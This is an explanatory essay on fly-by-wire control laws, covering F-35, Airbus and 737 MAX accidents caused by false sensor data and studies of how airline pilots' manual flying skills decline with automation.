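The F-35's computers were also using false air data in the crash at Hill Air Force Base, Utah, on 19 October 2022, but this time the fault developed within three seconds. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2023) reconstructs the accident from the flight recorder.

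An F-35A has a probe and a set of flush pressure ports on each side of its nose. Software combines their readings into an estimate of speed, altitude, angle of attack and sideslip, the sideways angle between the nose and the oncoming air. The control law's on-board model uses these figures to predict how much effect each control surface will have. If the estimate is wrong, the predictions and the resulting commands are wrong too.

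The aircraft was third in a flight of four returning to land, and it flew into the wake of the aircraft ahead. The times below are in seconds after 18:08 local time.

| Seconds | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 | The aircraft enters the wake, and the pilot feels a "burble" |
| 29 | The software has rejected the left probe, and a caution tells the pilot that the air data are degraded |
| 30 | The aircraft leaves the wake. The pilot finds that it is not responding properly and selects full afterburner |
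| 33 | The aircraft banks sharply to the left |
| 34 | It departs from controlled flight |
| 35 | The pilot applies full stick against the bank |
| 36 | He ejects, about 200 feet above the ground |

The turbulence itself did little harm, but it disturbed the pressure at the sensors. In response, the software rejected the left probe altogether. It switched to a backup source each time the right probe's reading went outside its limits, and switched back when the reading recovered.

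Switching between two sources that disagree would make the control surfaces jump. To prevent this, the software adds a correction, which the engineers call a "sump", and lets it fade over about four seconds. This works well for a single switch, but at Hill the switches came so close together that each correction was added to what remained of the earlier ones.

This error can build up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the backup source correctly reads 10 degrees and the probe reads 20 when the software rejects it. A 10-degree correction keeps the estimate steady at first, then fades evenly to zero over four seconds. If the probe recovers and fails again in the same way every half-second, the overlapping corrections add up to an error of about 41 degrees at the sixth rejection.

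The real error exceeded 40 degrees. An F-35 test pilot watching from the ground saw the tails, flaps and rudders making large, rapid movements, probably as fast as their actuators allowed. He estimated that the aircraft was flying 30 to 40 degrees sideways. The control law normally limits sideslip to 8 degrees on approach.

Investigators reproduced the sensor rejections in the simulator at Hill, without turbulence. The simulated aircraft went out of control every time, with no clear warning, and the loss of control was more violent when the pilot fought harder to keep control. Simulators are approximate, but this is better evidence than most accident reports offer, because it tests whether a different pilot could have done better with the same computers.

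The board found one significant human contributing factor: the pilot was about 3,600 feet behind the aircraft in front, when the local procedure for light winds required 9,000. His wingman had heard that the procedure was in force but had not passed it on, though the whole flight should have known from the reported wind.

Better spacing might well have prevented the crash, but the spacing rule was meant to keep aircraft from rolling in a wake near the ground, not to protect their air data. The F-35 had flown more than 600,000 hours with no known case of a wake affecting its sensors in this way. The U.S. Air Force board also judged the general F-35 guidance on wakes inadequate, because the equivalent F-16 manual specified at least 6,000 feet of spacing. Air Combat Command, which published the findings, valued the aircraft at about $166.3 million.

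### Ice in the landing gear at Eielson

The F-35A that crashed at Eielson Air Force Base, Alaska, on 28 January 2025 had accurate air data but was using the wrong control law. Designers use a different law, usually with less feedback, when an aircraft is on the ground, because its wheels stop it from pitching and rolling freely. A law that keeps increasing its correction until the aircraft reaches the target would therefore build up large commands on the runway.

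The computers must detect whether the aircraft is flying. The F-35A has five weight-on-wheels sensors, which respond to the compression of the landing-gear struts, and its computers change to the on-ground law when three of the five indicate contact. Two false readings therefore cannot cause the change in flight, but the rule fails when one cause affects several struts.

The cause was water in the hydraulic fluid. The temperature was about −18°C, and investigators found that roughly a third of the fluid in the nose strut and the right main strut was water. After take-off the nose gear did not retract properly. When the pilot lowered it again, the nosewheel locked about 17 degrees to the left.

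The pilot stayed near the base and joined a conference call with five Lockheed Martin engineers, including specialists in software, flight safety and landing gear. After about 50 minutes he tried to straighten the nosewheel with two touch-and-go landings, in which the aircraft touches the runway and takes off again.

The F-35's nosewheel stayed crooked, and ice now kept the main struts from extending fully. As the aircraft climbed away from its second touch-and-go, the sensors indicated that it was still on the ground. The computers switched to the on-ground control law, and the aircraft became uncontrollable. The pilot ejected about 20 seconds after lift-off and suffered minor injuries. The aircraft fell almost vertically. Aerossurance's *Cold Comfort Conference Call* gives the loss as $196.5 million.

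The sensors had probably measured the struts correctly, but with the struts frozen, their compression no longer showed whether the wheels were on the ground. More sensors of the same kind would not have helped, but airspeed and height above the ground could have shown that the aircraft was airborne.

Designers also have to guard against computers that are too slow to recognize a landing. When a Lufthansa A320 landed in the wet at Warsaw in 1993, its logic took about nine seconds to register the touchdown, which delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. Making the on-ground law harder to select can therefore make landing more dangerous.

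Lockheed Martin had warned in its April 2024 maintenance newsletter, nine months before the Eielson crash, that extreme cold could affect the weight-on-wheels sensors and make the aircraft hard to control. The board president concluded that, if the people on the call had consulted the newsletter, they would probably have advised a full-stop landing or a controlled ejection instead of a second touch-and-go. He also blamed poor control of the base's hydraulic fluid and failures to follow the servicing procedures.

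Nine days later another F-35 at the base had a similar icing problem and landed safely.

### A fast landing at Eglin

The F-35 crash at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, on 19 May 2020 began with pilot error. The pilot was landing at night and did not disengage the automatic speed hold, which was set to 202 knots. His approach was 50 knots too fast and too shallow, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Eglin F-35 Crash Blamed on Landing Speed*.

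At that speed the dynamic pressure was about 1.8 times its normal landing value, so an extra degree of angle of attack added about 1.8 times as much lift as the pilot was used to. The F-35 touched down hard and bounced, its nose pitched up and down, and his corrections fell out of phase with the motion. This was a pilot-induced oscillation, like the one that wrecked the YF-22. The pilot's rapid commands saturated the flight controls.

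The pilot then pulled the stick fully back and held it there for about three seconds. The aircraft did not respond, so he ejected. The board found that the two main causes of the crash were the excessive speed and the behaviour of the horizontal tails, which had worked against apparently correct efforts to recover.

A control law with an accumulating term can keep holding the nose down after the control surfaces reach their limits, even when the pilot pulls back. If a few large errors have built up a 15-degree nose-down command, and pulling the stick back reduces it by 5 degrees a second, the tail will still hold the nose down for the first three seconds. Many control laws stop the accumulation when the surfaces reach their limits. Accumulation is only one possible explanation of what happened at Eglin.

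Neither the pilots' training nor their manuals covered this part of the control logic, and the board found that the simulator did not reproduce the aircraft's behaviour in this situation. A pilot could have practised many hard landings in the simulator without learning that the stick might stop working.

The pilot created the emergency, but the control law made his last attempt to escape it ineffective. The board also listed the helmet display, the oxygen system and training as contributing factors, so it is difficult to divide the blame.

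### Control-law faults in stable airliners

Airliners with positive static margins have had similar faults, usually with better outcomes. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending spikes of false data, including very high angles of attack.

The control law averaged two of the three angle-of-attack values and used the third as a check. If a value jumped too far from the others, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds and then returned to current values. This filtered out single spikes, and multiple spikes at most spacings, but if another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as real.

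The computers twice ordered the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. In the more violent event, the elevators moved about 10 degrees, the nose dropped to more than 8 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 690 feet. The captain immediately pulled back on his stick, but for the first second or two this seemed to have no effect. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, many because they hit the ceiling. The crew landed at Learmonth about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

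The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that this flaw had caused a pitch-down only once in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Testing was very unlikely to find such a fault by chance, which is consistent with Butler and Finelli's calculations on rare failures.

In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar angles as it climbed out of Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, the only correct one, because it disagreed with the other two. The stall protection then pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet, descending at up to 4,000 feet a minute. The pilots stopped the descent by holding the stick well back. On advice from the airline's engineers, they then switched off one of the air data units, which moved the aircraft to a simpler control law without that protection.

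On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from the pilots and diverted to Tampa, where about 15 people went to hospital. The autopilot stayed engaged throughout. Investigators initially identified one of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers as the likely source. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in computers running a recent version of the software. At the end of November, EASA ordered airlines to change the software or the computer before the next passenger flight. About 6,000 aircraft needed the change, and airlines completed it on most of them within a few days.

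Solar radiation is a plausible explanation because a charged particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory. Some space-weather scientists objected that solar activity had been ordinary that day and suggested a cosmic ray from outside the solar system instead. Either way, the newer software version probably handled corrupted data poorly, since returning to the previous version fixed most aircraft.

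### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX does not depend on artificial stability, and cables and hydraulics still link the pilot's control column to the elevators. Its larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled near a stall, so Boeing added a function called MCAS that trims the nose down at high angles of attack.

MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly moved the tailplane nose-down, by up to 2.5 degrees each time, and started again a few seconds after the pilots trimmed the tailplane back. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board.

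The same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the night before. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit suggested switching off the electric trim, and the crew flew on to Jakarta by turning the trim wheel by hand. The flight is one of the closest cases to a test of whether a human can save an aircraft by disconnecting a computer function.

Disconnecting MCAS was not always enough. The stable airframe also gave the Ethiopian crew time to switch off the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying so fast, with the tailplane so far out of position, that they did not have the strength to turn the trim wheel far enough by hand. They turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS moved the tailplane again.

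### Without the computers

Disconnecting the computers would have been far more dangerous in the B-2 and the F-35s. If the B-2 diverged as fast as Ashkenas and Klyde's flying wing, an error would double every 0.93 seconds. A two-degree error would then grow to about nine degrees in the two seconds a pilot might need to notice the problem, disconnect the augmentation and adjust to the bare airframe.

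A very good pilot might just recover from that in clear air, but the B-2 was close to the ground and near its stalling speed. If the F-35 diverged at 1.5 per second, the rate Grauer calculated for the X-29 on approach, an error would grow twentyfold in two seconds. No official figure for the F-35's growth rate appears to be public, and it may well be lower on approach. The test pilots in the Boeing simulator could land an aircraft with good characteristics when errors took two seconds to double, though they had prepared for it.

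In December 2004, an Air Force F-22 went out of control just after take-off from Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada, and crashed after the pilot ejected. A brief loss of power on the ground had disabled all three of its rotation-rate sensors without a warning to the pilot. The computers, engines and control surfaces still worked, but the control law lacked the signals it needed to stabilise the aircraft. Investigators concluded that an F-22 cannot be flown with all three sensors failed. The accident came close to a test of unaided human control, but the control law was still operating along with the pilot, so the crash does not show what a person could do with direct control of the surfaces.

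Other changes would probably have helped more than a human takeover.

| Accident | Time available to the pilot | A change that might have kept the aircraft flying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B-2, Guam | 17 s from lift-off to the crash | A backup law using rotation and acceleration, without angle of attack |
| F-35A, Hill | 7 s from the first caution to ejection | Fixed air data values suited to landing |
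| F-35A, Eielson | 20 s from lift-off to ejection | Keeping the in-flight law when height and airspeed contradict the struts |
| F-35A, Eglin | About 3 s with the stick fully back | Abandoning the landing before touchdown |

The F-16 has a version of the fallback suggested for Hill. If its air data fail, the flight computer uses fixed gains, with one set for when the landing gear is down. These are less precise than gains based on good data, but they do not depend on an angle-of-attack estimate that could be 40 degrees wrong. Designers still have to decide when the computer should switch to them, and at Hill the software did not recognise that its combined estimate was wrong.

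Pilots could detect some of these errors. The B-2 crew took off in daylight and could have seen by glancing outside that the aircraft was not diving. The Hill pilot noticed within about a second of the caution that his aircraft was not responding properly. Neither had a way to make the computers ignore the false data in the few seconds available. A switch to do this might have helped at Guam, but a crew would have to decide correctly and immediately whether to use it, and pressing it by mistake would create a new emergency.

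People had much more time to prevent these accidents than to respond once the emergencies began. The Air Force had two years to record the drying technique for the B-2, and the Hill pilots could have flown further apart. At Eielson, the engineers and the pilot had a 50-minute call, and a written warning already existed. Once the F-35 lifted off in its on-ground control law, the pilot had 20 seconds to work out a cause that nobody on the call had identified.

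### What accident reports leave out

After a crash, the US Air Force normally runs two investigations. A safety board looks for ways to prevent another accident and keeps its report confidential, partly so that witnesses will speak freely. An accident investigation board then prepares a public report and preserves evidence for lawsuits, claims and disciplinary action. The confidential reports on the B-2 and F-35 crashes may therefore include technical causes or disagreements that outsiders cannot see.

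The public boards decide causes on the "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that a cause is more likely than not. An engineer would want stronger evidence before redesigning a control law. The Hill board's explanation is unusually well supported because the flight recorder and the simulator agree. At Guam, the recalibration is consistent with the wrong airspeed, but nobody has published a comparable reconstruction of how the three sensors' errors led the flight computers to calculate a negative angle of attack.

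Near misses are harder to find than crashes. At Hill, the aircraft had passed through another patch of disturbed air about 40 seconds earlier. Its sensors had fluctuated then too, but the pilot received no caution and noticed no change in handling. If he had landed safely, probably nobody would have examined the data. Similarly, B-2s with moist sensors had flown normally after earlier calibrations, which made the problem look harmless.

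The reports also give little idea of how common such failures are. The worldwide F-35 fleet passed one million flight hours in 2025, and three of its crashes by then had involved the flight control logic or its data, or about one per 330,000 hours. With only three events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one per 110,000 hours to one per 1.6 million. The three crashes also had quite different causes, and people contributed to each.

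Even the upper end of that range is far from the civil target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The comparison is partly unfair, because fighter pilots can eject and the military accepts more risk. But it suggests that, for an aircraft like this, the risk of losing every computer may matter less than the risk of the computers using bad data.

Accident reports do not cover the gusts that flight control computers corrected. If an unstable aircraft's departures from steady flight double every half-second without correction, its computers must keep it steady through 7,200 doubling times in an hour. In that sense they save the aircraft on every flight, but a designer without computers would not have made it unstable. A fairer comparison is with a stable aircraft doing the same job, but accident reports contain no data on such an aircraft, which would have its own accidents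 and might be easier to detect or less able to escape an attack.

The US Air Force credits the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on its F-16s with saving more than ten pilots since 2014, usually after they had lost consciousness or become disoriented. The system records each recovery, so investigators can check what the aircraft was doing and how close it came to the ground.

The safety benefit of envelope protection is harder to judge. When US Airways flight 1549 ditched in the Hudson River in January 2009, the captain held his stick fully back just before touchdown, and the A320's protection kept the wing from stalling. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the same control law had also softened his nose-up inputs, so the aircraft hit the water with its nose lower than he had commanded. Everyone on board survived.

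## Evidence on pilots' dependence on automation

The captain of US Airways flight 1549 relied on the computers to keep the wing from stalling. An F-35 pilot cannot keep the aircraft pointing the right way without computers, and an airline pilot in cruise relies on them to follow the route. Automation dependence is reliance that leaves a pilot less able to monitor the automation or fly without it. It is mainly a risk in the last case, because the autopilot does work that the pilot once practised.

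### What practice can replace

Practice can do little to help a pilot who loses the stabilising feedback in a very unstable aircraft, because errors grow too large before even a well-trained pilot's first correction takes effect. F-35 pilots also have no skill at flying without this feedback to lose, since nobody flies the aircraft that way, even in training. Practice would help more in a mildly unstable aircraft, like those that Schuler and Dahl's test pilots landed in the simulator.

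Envelope protection is easier to do without. Pilots flew for decades without it, avoiding stalls by watching airspeed, pitch attitude and thrust, and they can still do so as long as they know the protection has gone. But protection has one benefit that practice can't fully match. If the computers prevent a stall, a pilot escaping a sudden downdraught near the ground can pull fully back at once. Without them, the pilot has to feel for the edge of the stall and will usually stop short of it.

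Every airline pilot learned in training to hold an altitude and follow a route by hand. Researchers can use a simulator to test how well pilots retain these skills after years of automated flying.

### Handling skills

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and steers the autopilot along it. They flew first with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to move the controls), and finally by hand using only the basic instruments ("raw data").

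Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised raw-data flying to keep their skills sharp, but most did it well. On the raw-data approach, one pilot strayed fully off the radio beam that marks the runway centreline and two strayed off the beam that marks the descent path. They noticed quickly and broke off the approach. Speed control was less reliable. During missed approaches in one of the hand-flown conditions, pilots missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 32 in the other. Casner and colleagues judged the handling skills rusty but largely intact. They could not tell how much skill the pilots had lost because they had no measurements from earlier in the pilots' careers.

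For *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), Ebbatson had 66 pilots fly a Boeing 737 simulator on one engine, with no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. They approached through cloud in a changing crosswind and had to climb away when the runway did not appear. Examiners rated 22% of them as noticeably weaker than the rest, though still tolerable. None of the 66 had failed the licence check just before the experiment. Ebbatson and three colleagues published the main results in 2010.

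Ebbatson found that the number of approaches a pilot had flown by hand in the past month predicted how well the pilot flew, but total flight hours did not. The link was clearest for airspeed, where recent practice explained about a fifth of the differences in how steadily pilots held their speed. He compared practice with more than 70 measures of performance, of which three or four would be expected to pass his 5% significance test by chance. Twelve passed for recent practice and six for career hand-flying experience.

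This doesn't prove that practice made the difference. Ebbatson points out that how much pilots fly by hand depends partly on their attitude to it, and confident pilots may switch off the autopilot more often because they already fly well.

Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) largely avoids that problem, because the airline's schedules determined how often the 126 pilots in the study landed. The airline also chose the pilots at random rather than taking volunteers. Each pilot flew a raw-data approach to Munich in a simulator, in gusty wind with the cloud base at 270 feet. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) gives the make-up of the four groups.

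| Group | Average age | Average flight hours | Landings in the past 30 days | Years since flight school |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-haul first officers (A320) | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 6 |
| Short-haul captains (A320) | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18 |
| Long-haul first officers (A340) | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Long-haul captains (A340) | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24 |

Long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and a pilot's fleet predicted accuracy better than age, rank or total hours did. Age is an unlikely explanation, because the short-haul captains were on average seven years older than the long-haul first officers. The aircraft is harder to rule out, because the A340 is more than four times as heavy as the A320 and no pilot flew both. Airbus designs the two to handle alike, but Haslbeck and colleagues warn that the effects of aircraft and practice could be confounded.

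Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared the two extreme groups in an earlier paper, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*. They tested 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers, who were probably also among the 126. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers deviated by more than a licence test allows. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the failures alone are weak evidence of a difference between the groups. The captains' average deviations were more than twice as large as the first officers', which is stronger evidence.

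Pilots are not always good judges of their own skill. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. They thought they were still highly skilled, but their flying fell below the standard for an airline licence. Ebbatson's pilots were less confident, and 77% said that operating automated aircraft had made their hand-flying worse.

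All the "manual" flying in the Airbus simulators went through a working control law. Haslbeck and colleagues found that pilots who mostly moved the stick along one axis at a time flew more accurately. This technique suits an Airbus because its normal control law makes up for the lift lost in a turn. In a conventional aircraft, or an Airbus in direct law (its simplest backup), the pilot has to pull back while banking. A pilot could therefore hand-fly every approach in normal law and still be unprepared to fly without it.

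Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that Sunjoo Advani, who runs a training consultancy, asked a senior examiner to fly straight and level in direct law, and the examiner struggled. Advani says he has seen this repeatedly but gives no count. In a separate analysis of flight data from one airline outside Europe, 25% to 30% of pilots began to make large rudder inputs after disconnecting the autopilot on approach.

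### Thinking skills

Casner and colleagues found much larger problems when the pilots had to do the mental work that automation usually does for them. In some runs the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer or its map. In others, the experimenters secretly switched off the cockpit's fault warnings and made an instrument give false readings.

| Task | Error | Pilots who made it |
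| --- | --- | --- |
| Navigating by radio beacons | Misjudged the point for breaking off the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Navigating by radio beacons | Did not fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |
| Navigating by radio beacons | Descended below the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| One false altimeter | Left the assigned height | 12 of 16 |
| One false heading indicator | Left the assigned heading | 6 of 16 |
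| False airspeed on every instrument | Flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning | 15 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation task without any of the errors the experimenters were looking for. The pilots lost track of where they were and what came next, but almost all of them could still tune a beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked.

When one altimeter gave a false reading, 12 pilots left their assigned altitude, although another altimeter in the cockpit was correct. When every airspeed reading was false, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning but only five added thrust, and half of them triggered the warning between four and 13 times. Pilots who said they had practised confusing instrument failures in their airline's training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

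Roughly every two minutes, the experimenters also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be between about 0.1 and 0.8. The correlation also doesn't show what caused the errors, because an inattentive pilot might do badly with or without years of using automation.

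Time away from flying seems to affect the same kind of skill. *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a US government study that ended in 2024, compared eight pilots who were still flying with eight who had not flown for 6 to 12 months and eight who had not flown for one to two years. Knowledge of how the autopilot and flight management system work and interact faded most easily. Collecting information, combining it and estimating from it also seemed more vulnerable than planning or communication. This ranking is tentative because the groups were small, and the study examined the effects of not flying, not of years of flying with automation.

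### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, predicted much of this in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and flight decks. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, but leave people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over is harder than the original job because the situation is abnormal and the automation has left the person without recent practice.

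In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described several problems with relying on people to monitor an automated system and take over when it fails. Physical skills deteriorate without use. Seldom-used knowledge becomes harder to recall, and someone who has only been monitoring needs time to work out what the system is doing. Nobody can watch attentively for long when almost nothing happens. Automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. She concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

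The simulator studies support Bainbridge more strongly on knowledge and judgement than on handling. The pilots that Casner and colleagues tested could still fly an approach by hand, perhaps because they had learned it thoroughly before they moved to automated aircraft. Bainbridge expected this, and warned that the first generation of operators relied on skills learned by hand that later generations might never acquire. Casner and colleagues give the same warning about cutting hand-flying from basic training. Their finding that practice with familiar failures did not help complicates her remedy, because training has to prepare pilots for surprises.

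Laboratory work on complacency, or too little checking of automation that usually works, supports her view of monitoring. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer a marker and manage simulated fuel tanks while an automatic system watched for engine faults. People caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. They monitored it well in both conditions when they had no other task, so the failures came from how they divided their attention rather than from an inability to see the faults.

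Autopilots have masked faults from pilots by compensating for them. On 19 February 1985 an engine lost power on a China Airlines Boeing 747 at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The autopilot held the wings nearly level against the uneven thrust until it could move the controls no further. When the captain switched it off, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control. US investigators listed his reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause.

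### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two first officers at the controls. The French investigators, the BEA, recovered the flight recorders from the seabed two years later and reconstructed what happened.

| Time from the disconnection | Event |
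| --- | --- |
| 0 | Ice crystals block the airspeed probes, the readings disagree, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect. The computers revert to alternate law, which has no stall protection. |
| First seconds | The pilot flying takes over, corrects a roll and pulls the nose up. A stall warning sounds briefly. |
| Within a minute | The aircraft climbs at up to 7,000 feet a minute and loses speed. The other pilot reads out that they have lost the speeds and that the control law has changed. |
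| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The pilot selects full thrust and keeps pulling back. |
| About 1 minute | The climb ends near 38,000 feet, and the aircraft is stalled. |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the wing meets the air at more than 40 degrees. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board. |

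The crew could have kept the aircraft safe by holding its existing pitch attitude and thrust, which did not require quick reactions. Valid speed readings returned to the captain's display after about half a minute and to the standby instrument after less than a minute. The investigators studied 13 earlier cases in which similar Airbuses had lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Those aircraft generally stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, apart from some deliberate descents.

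Even so, reversion removed a limit and also left the pilot without a physical warning that the aircraft was slowing. A stable aircraft in direct law tends to drop its nose as it slows, unless the pilot holds it up or changes the trim. Alternate law on the A330 kept adjusting the trim to give the pilot the load factor he commanded with the stick, and the tailplane moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute. The pilot therefore did not feel the growing stick force that would have warned him in an older aircraft.

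The stall warning also misled the crew. The computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. Lowering the nose was the right response, but when the pilot briefly did so, the speed rose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the correction seemed to trigger it.

The BEA found that the Air France crew had never identified the stall. Neither first officer had trained in hand-flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. The autopilot's disconnection had startled them, and the cockpit did not display angle of attack. The pilots that Casner and colleagues later tested also followed false airspeed readings until the stall warning, but nearly all then worked out what was wrong. They were in a simulator, expected something to happen, and did not receive the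 many cockpit messages that the Air France crew did.

The crew depended on automation that had handled almost all of their high-altitude flying, and training could have reduced that dependence. If an X-29 lost all its computers on approach, an error would double more than a hundred times during a 54-second warning, and no training would let the pilot use that time.

### What regulators require

US airlines have had to train their pilots in hand-flying since 2019. The simulator exercises include slow flight, an instrument departure and arrival, the loss of reliable airspeed, and recovery from stalls and upsets. A working paper for ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, cites such rules as part of the FAA's approach to dependence on automation. For ordinary flights, the FAA's 2022 advisory circular on managing the flight path encourages airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand.

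European rules also require training in preventing and recovering from upsets, but EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) only recommends hand-flying practice on scheduled flights. It advises airlines to consider the weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience, and to describe in their manuals when pilots may practise. EASA is more cautious than the FAA about extensive hand-flying with passengers on board. European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except during take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect the automation whenever possible.

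Recent-experience rules require US and European pilots to make only three take-offs and landings in 90 days. The long-haul captains in the 57-pilot study made 3.4 landings a month, about three times the minimum, yet a quarter of them flew outside the licensing limits. The rules don't require a raw-data approach, and a pilot can meet them by taking over from the autopilot shortly before each touchdown.

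EASA also wants airlines to use recorded flight data to check whether hand-flying makes their flights less precise. The survey that Halldale reports suggests that more monitoring could further discourage hand-flying. Comments from training managers at 22 or 23 airlines (Halldale gives both figures) described pilots who avoid hand-flying because they fear that the data will flag a deviation. The less experienced pilots tended to practise least. Thirty per cent of the airlines admitted to limited knowledge of how well their pilots fly by hand. The percentages are rough because the survey covered so few airlines and the managers were answering for their own pilots.

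### Hard and soft limits

Airbus and Boeing disagree about what the computers should do when a pilot commands a dangerous maneuver. In an Airbus under normal law, the pilot cannot exceed a set angle of attack, a load factor of 2.5 g with the flaps up, or a bank of 67 degrees. In Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, such as the 777, the controls become heavier, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed the limit.

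Airbus's best argument for hard limits is that frightened people make mistakes in a few seconds that computers would not. On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop slowed too far on its approach to Buffalo, New York. Its stick pusher, which pushes the nose down near a stall, worked correctly, but the captain pulled back against it. The crash killed 50 people. A hard limit would have prevented him from holding the aircraft in the stall. It also lets a pilot pull fully back to escape rising ground without having to judge how much lift the wing can produce.

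Boeing's case against hard limits rests on emergencies that designers did not foresee. To recover from the dive, the China Airlines captain pulled about 5 g, twice the load for which the 747 was certified. Parts of the tail broke off, but everyone survived. With a 2.5 g limit, the aircraft would have needed much more height to recover. A defender of hard limits can answer that limits on bank and stall would probably have kept the aircraft from rolling over.

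False data, as on the Qantas A330 and the Lufthansa A321, is a stronger reason to let pilots override a limit. But pilots can use an override well only once they realise that the computers are wrong.

Fly-by-wire airliners from both makers crash too rarely, and differ in too many other ways, for accident rates to settle the dispute over hard limits. A reasonable compromise is a hard limit that depends on several independent measurements and that pilots can switch off in a simple, well-practised way.

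Designers of unstable fighters have less choice, because beyond a certain angle of attack the tail may not have enough power to bring the nose down. The F-16 therefore has hard limits on angle of attack and load factor. Some manoeuvres can still take it past those limits and into a deep stall, with the tail already fully deflected in the direction needed for recovery. The pilot then holds down an override switch and rocks the nose up and down in time with the aircraft's own motion until it swings low enough to recover. This is a rare case in which a pilot has to overrule the computers of an unstable aircraft, and it works because the rocking takes seconds, which is slow enough for a pilot to follow.

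### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system constantly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control from the pilot for a few seconds and makes the recovery.

A fighter in a 45-degree dive at 250 metres a second (about 490 knots) loses roughly 1,500 feet during a 5 g pull-up, and another 580 feet for every second the pull-up is delayed. Pilots dislike an automatic system that intervenes while they still intend to recover themselves, and in tests they found it intrusive if it acted more than about a second and a half before the last possible moment. The designers therefore made it act very late. They also let the pilot override it, and put avoiding harm and interference ahead of preventing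 collisions.

Practice cannot replace the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, because most of the pilots it saves are unable to fly the aircraft at that moment. Earlier fighters had ground-proximity warnings, but an unconscious pilot cannot respond to them. In May 2016 a student over Arizona passed out in a turn at more than 8 g. His F-16 dropped into a dive and exceeded 650 knots while his instructor shouted at him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and it levelled off at about 4,400 feet.

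By the early 2020s, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system was officially credited with saving about a dozen pilots and one fewer aircraft, since one of the F-16s had two people on board. The count has probably risen since. It depends on judgement, because a disoriented pilot might have recovered without the system, but the evidence is still unusually direct. According to the US Air Force, flying into the ground had caused about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

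The Air Force began installing a version of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-35A in 2019, about seven years ahead of the original plan. The programme estimated that it would prevent more than 26 crashes over the life of the fleet. No official count of the F-35 crashes it has prevented appears to be public. Its recovery manoeuvre relies on the same flight control computers that stabilise the aircraft, so the system could not have helped in the crash at Hill Air Force Base, where those computers were working from false air data.
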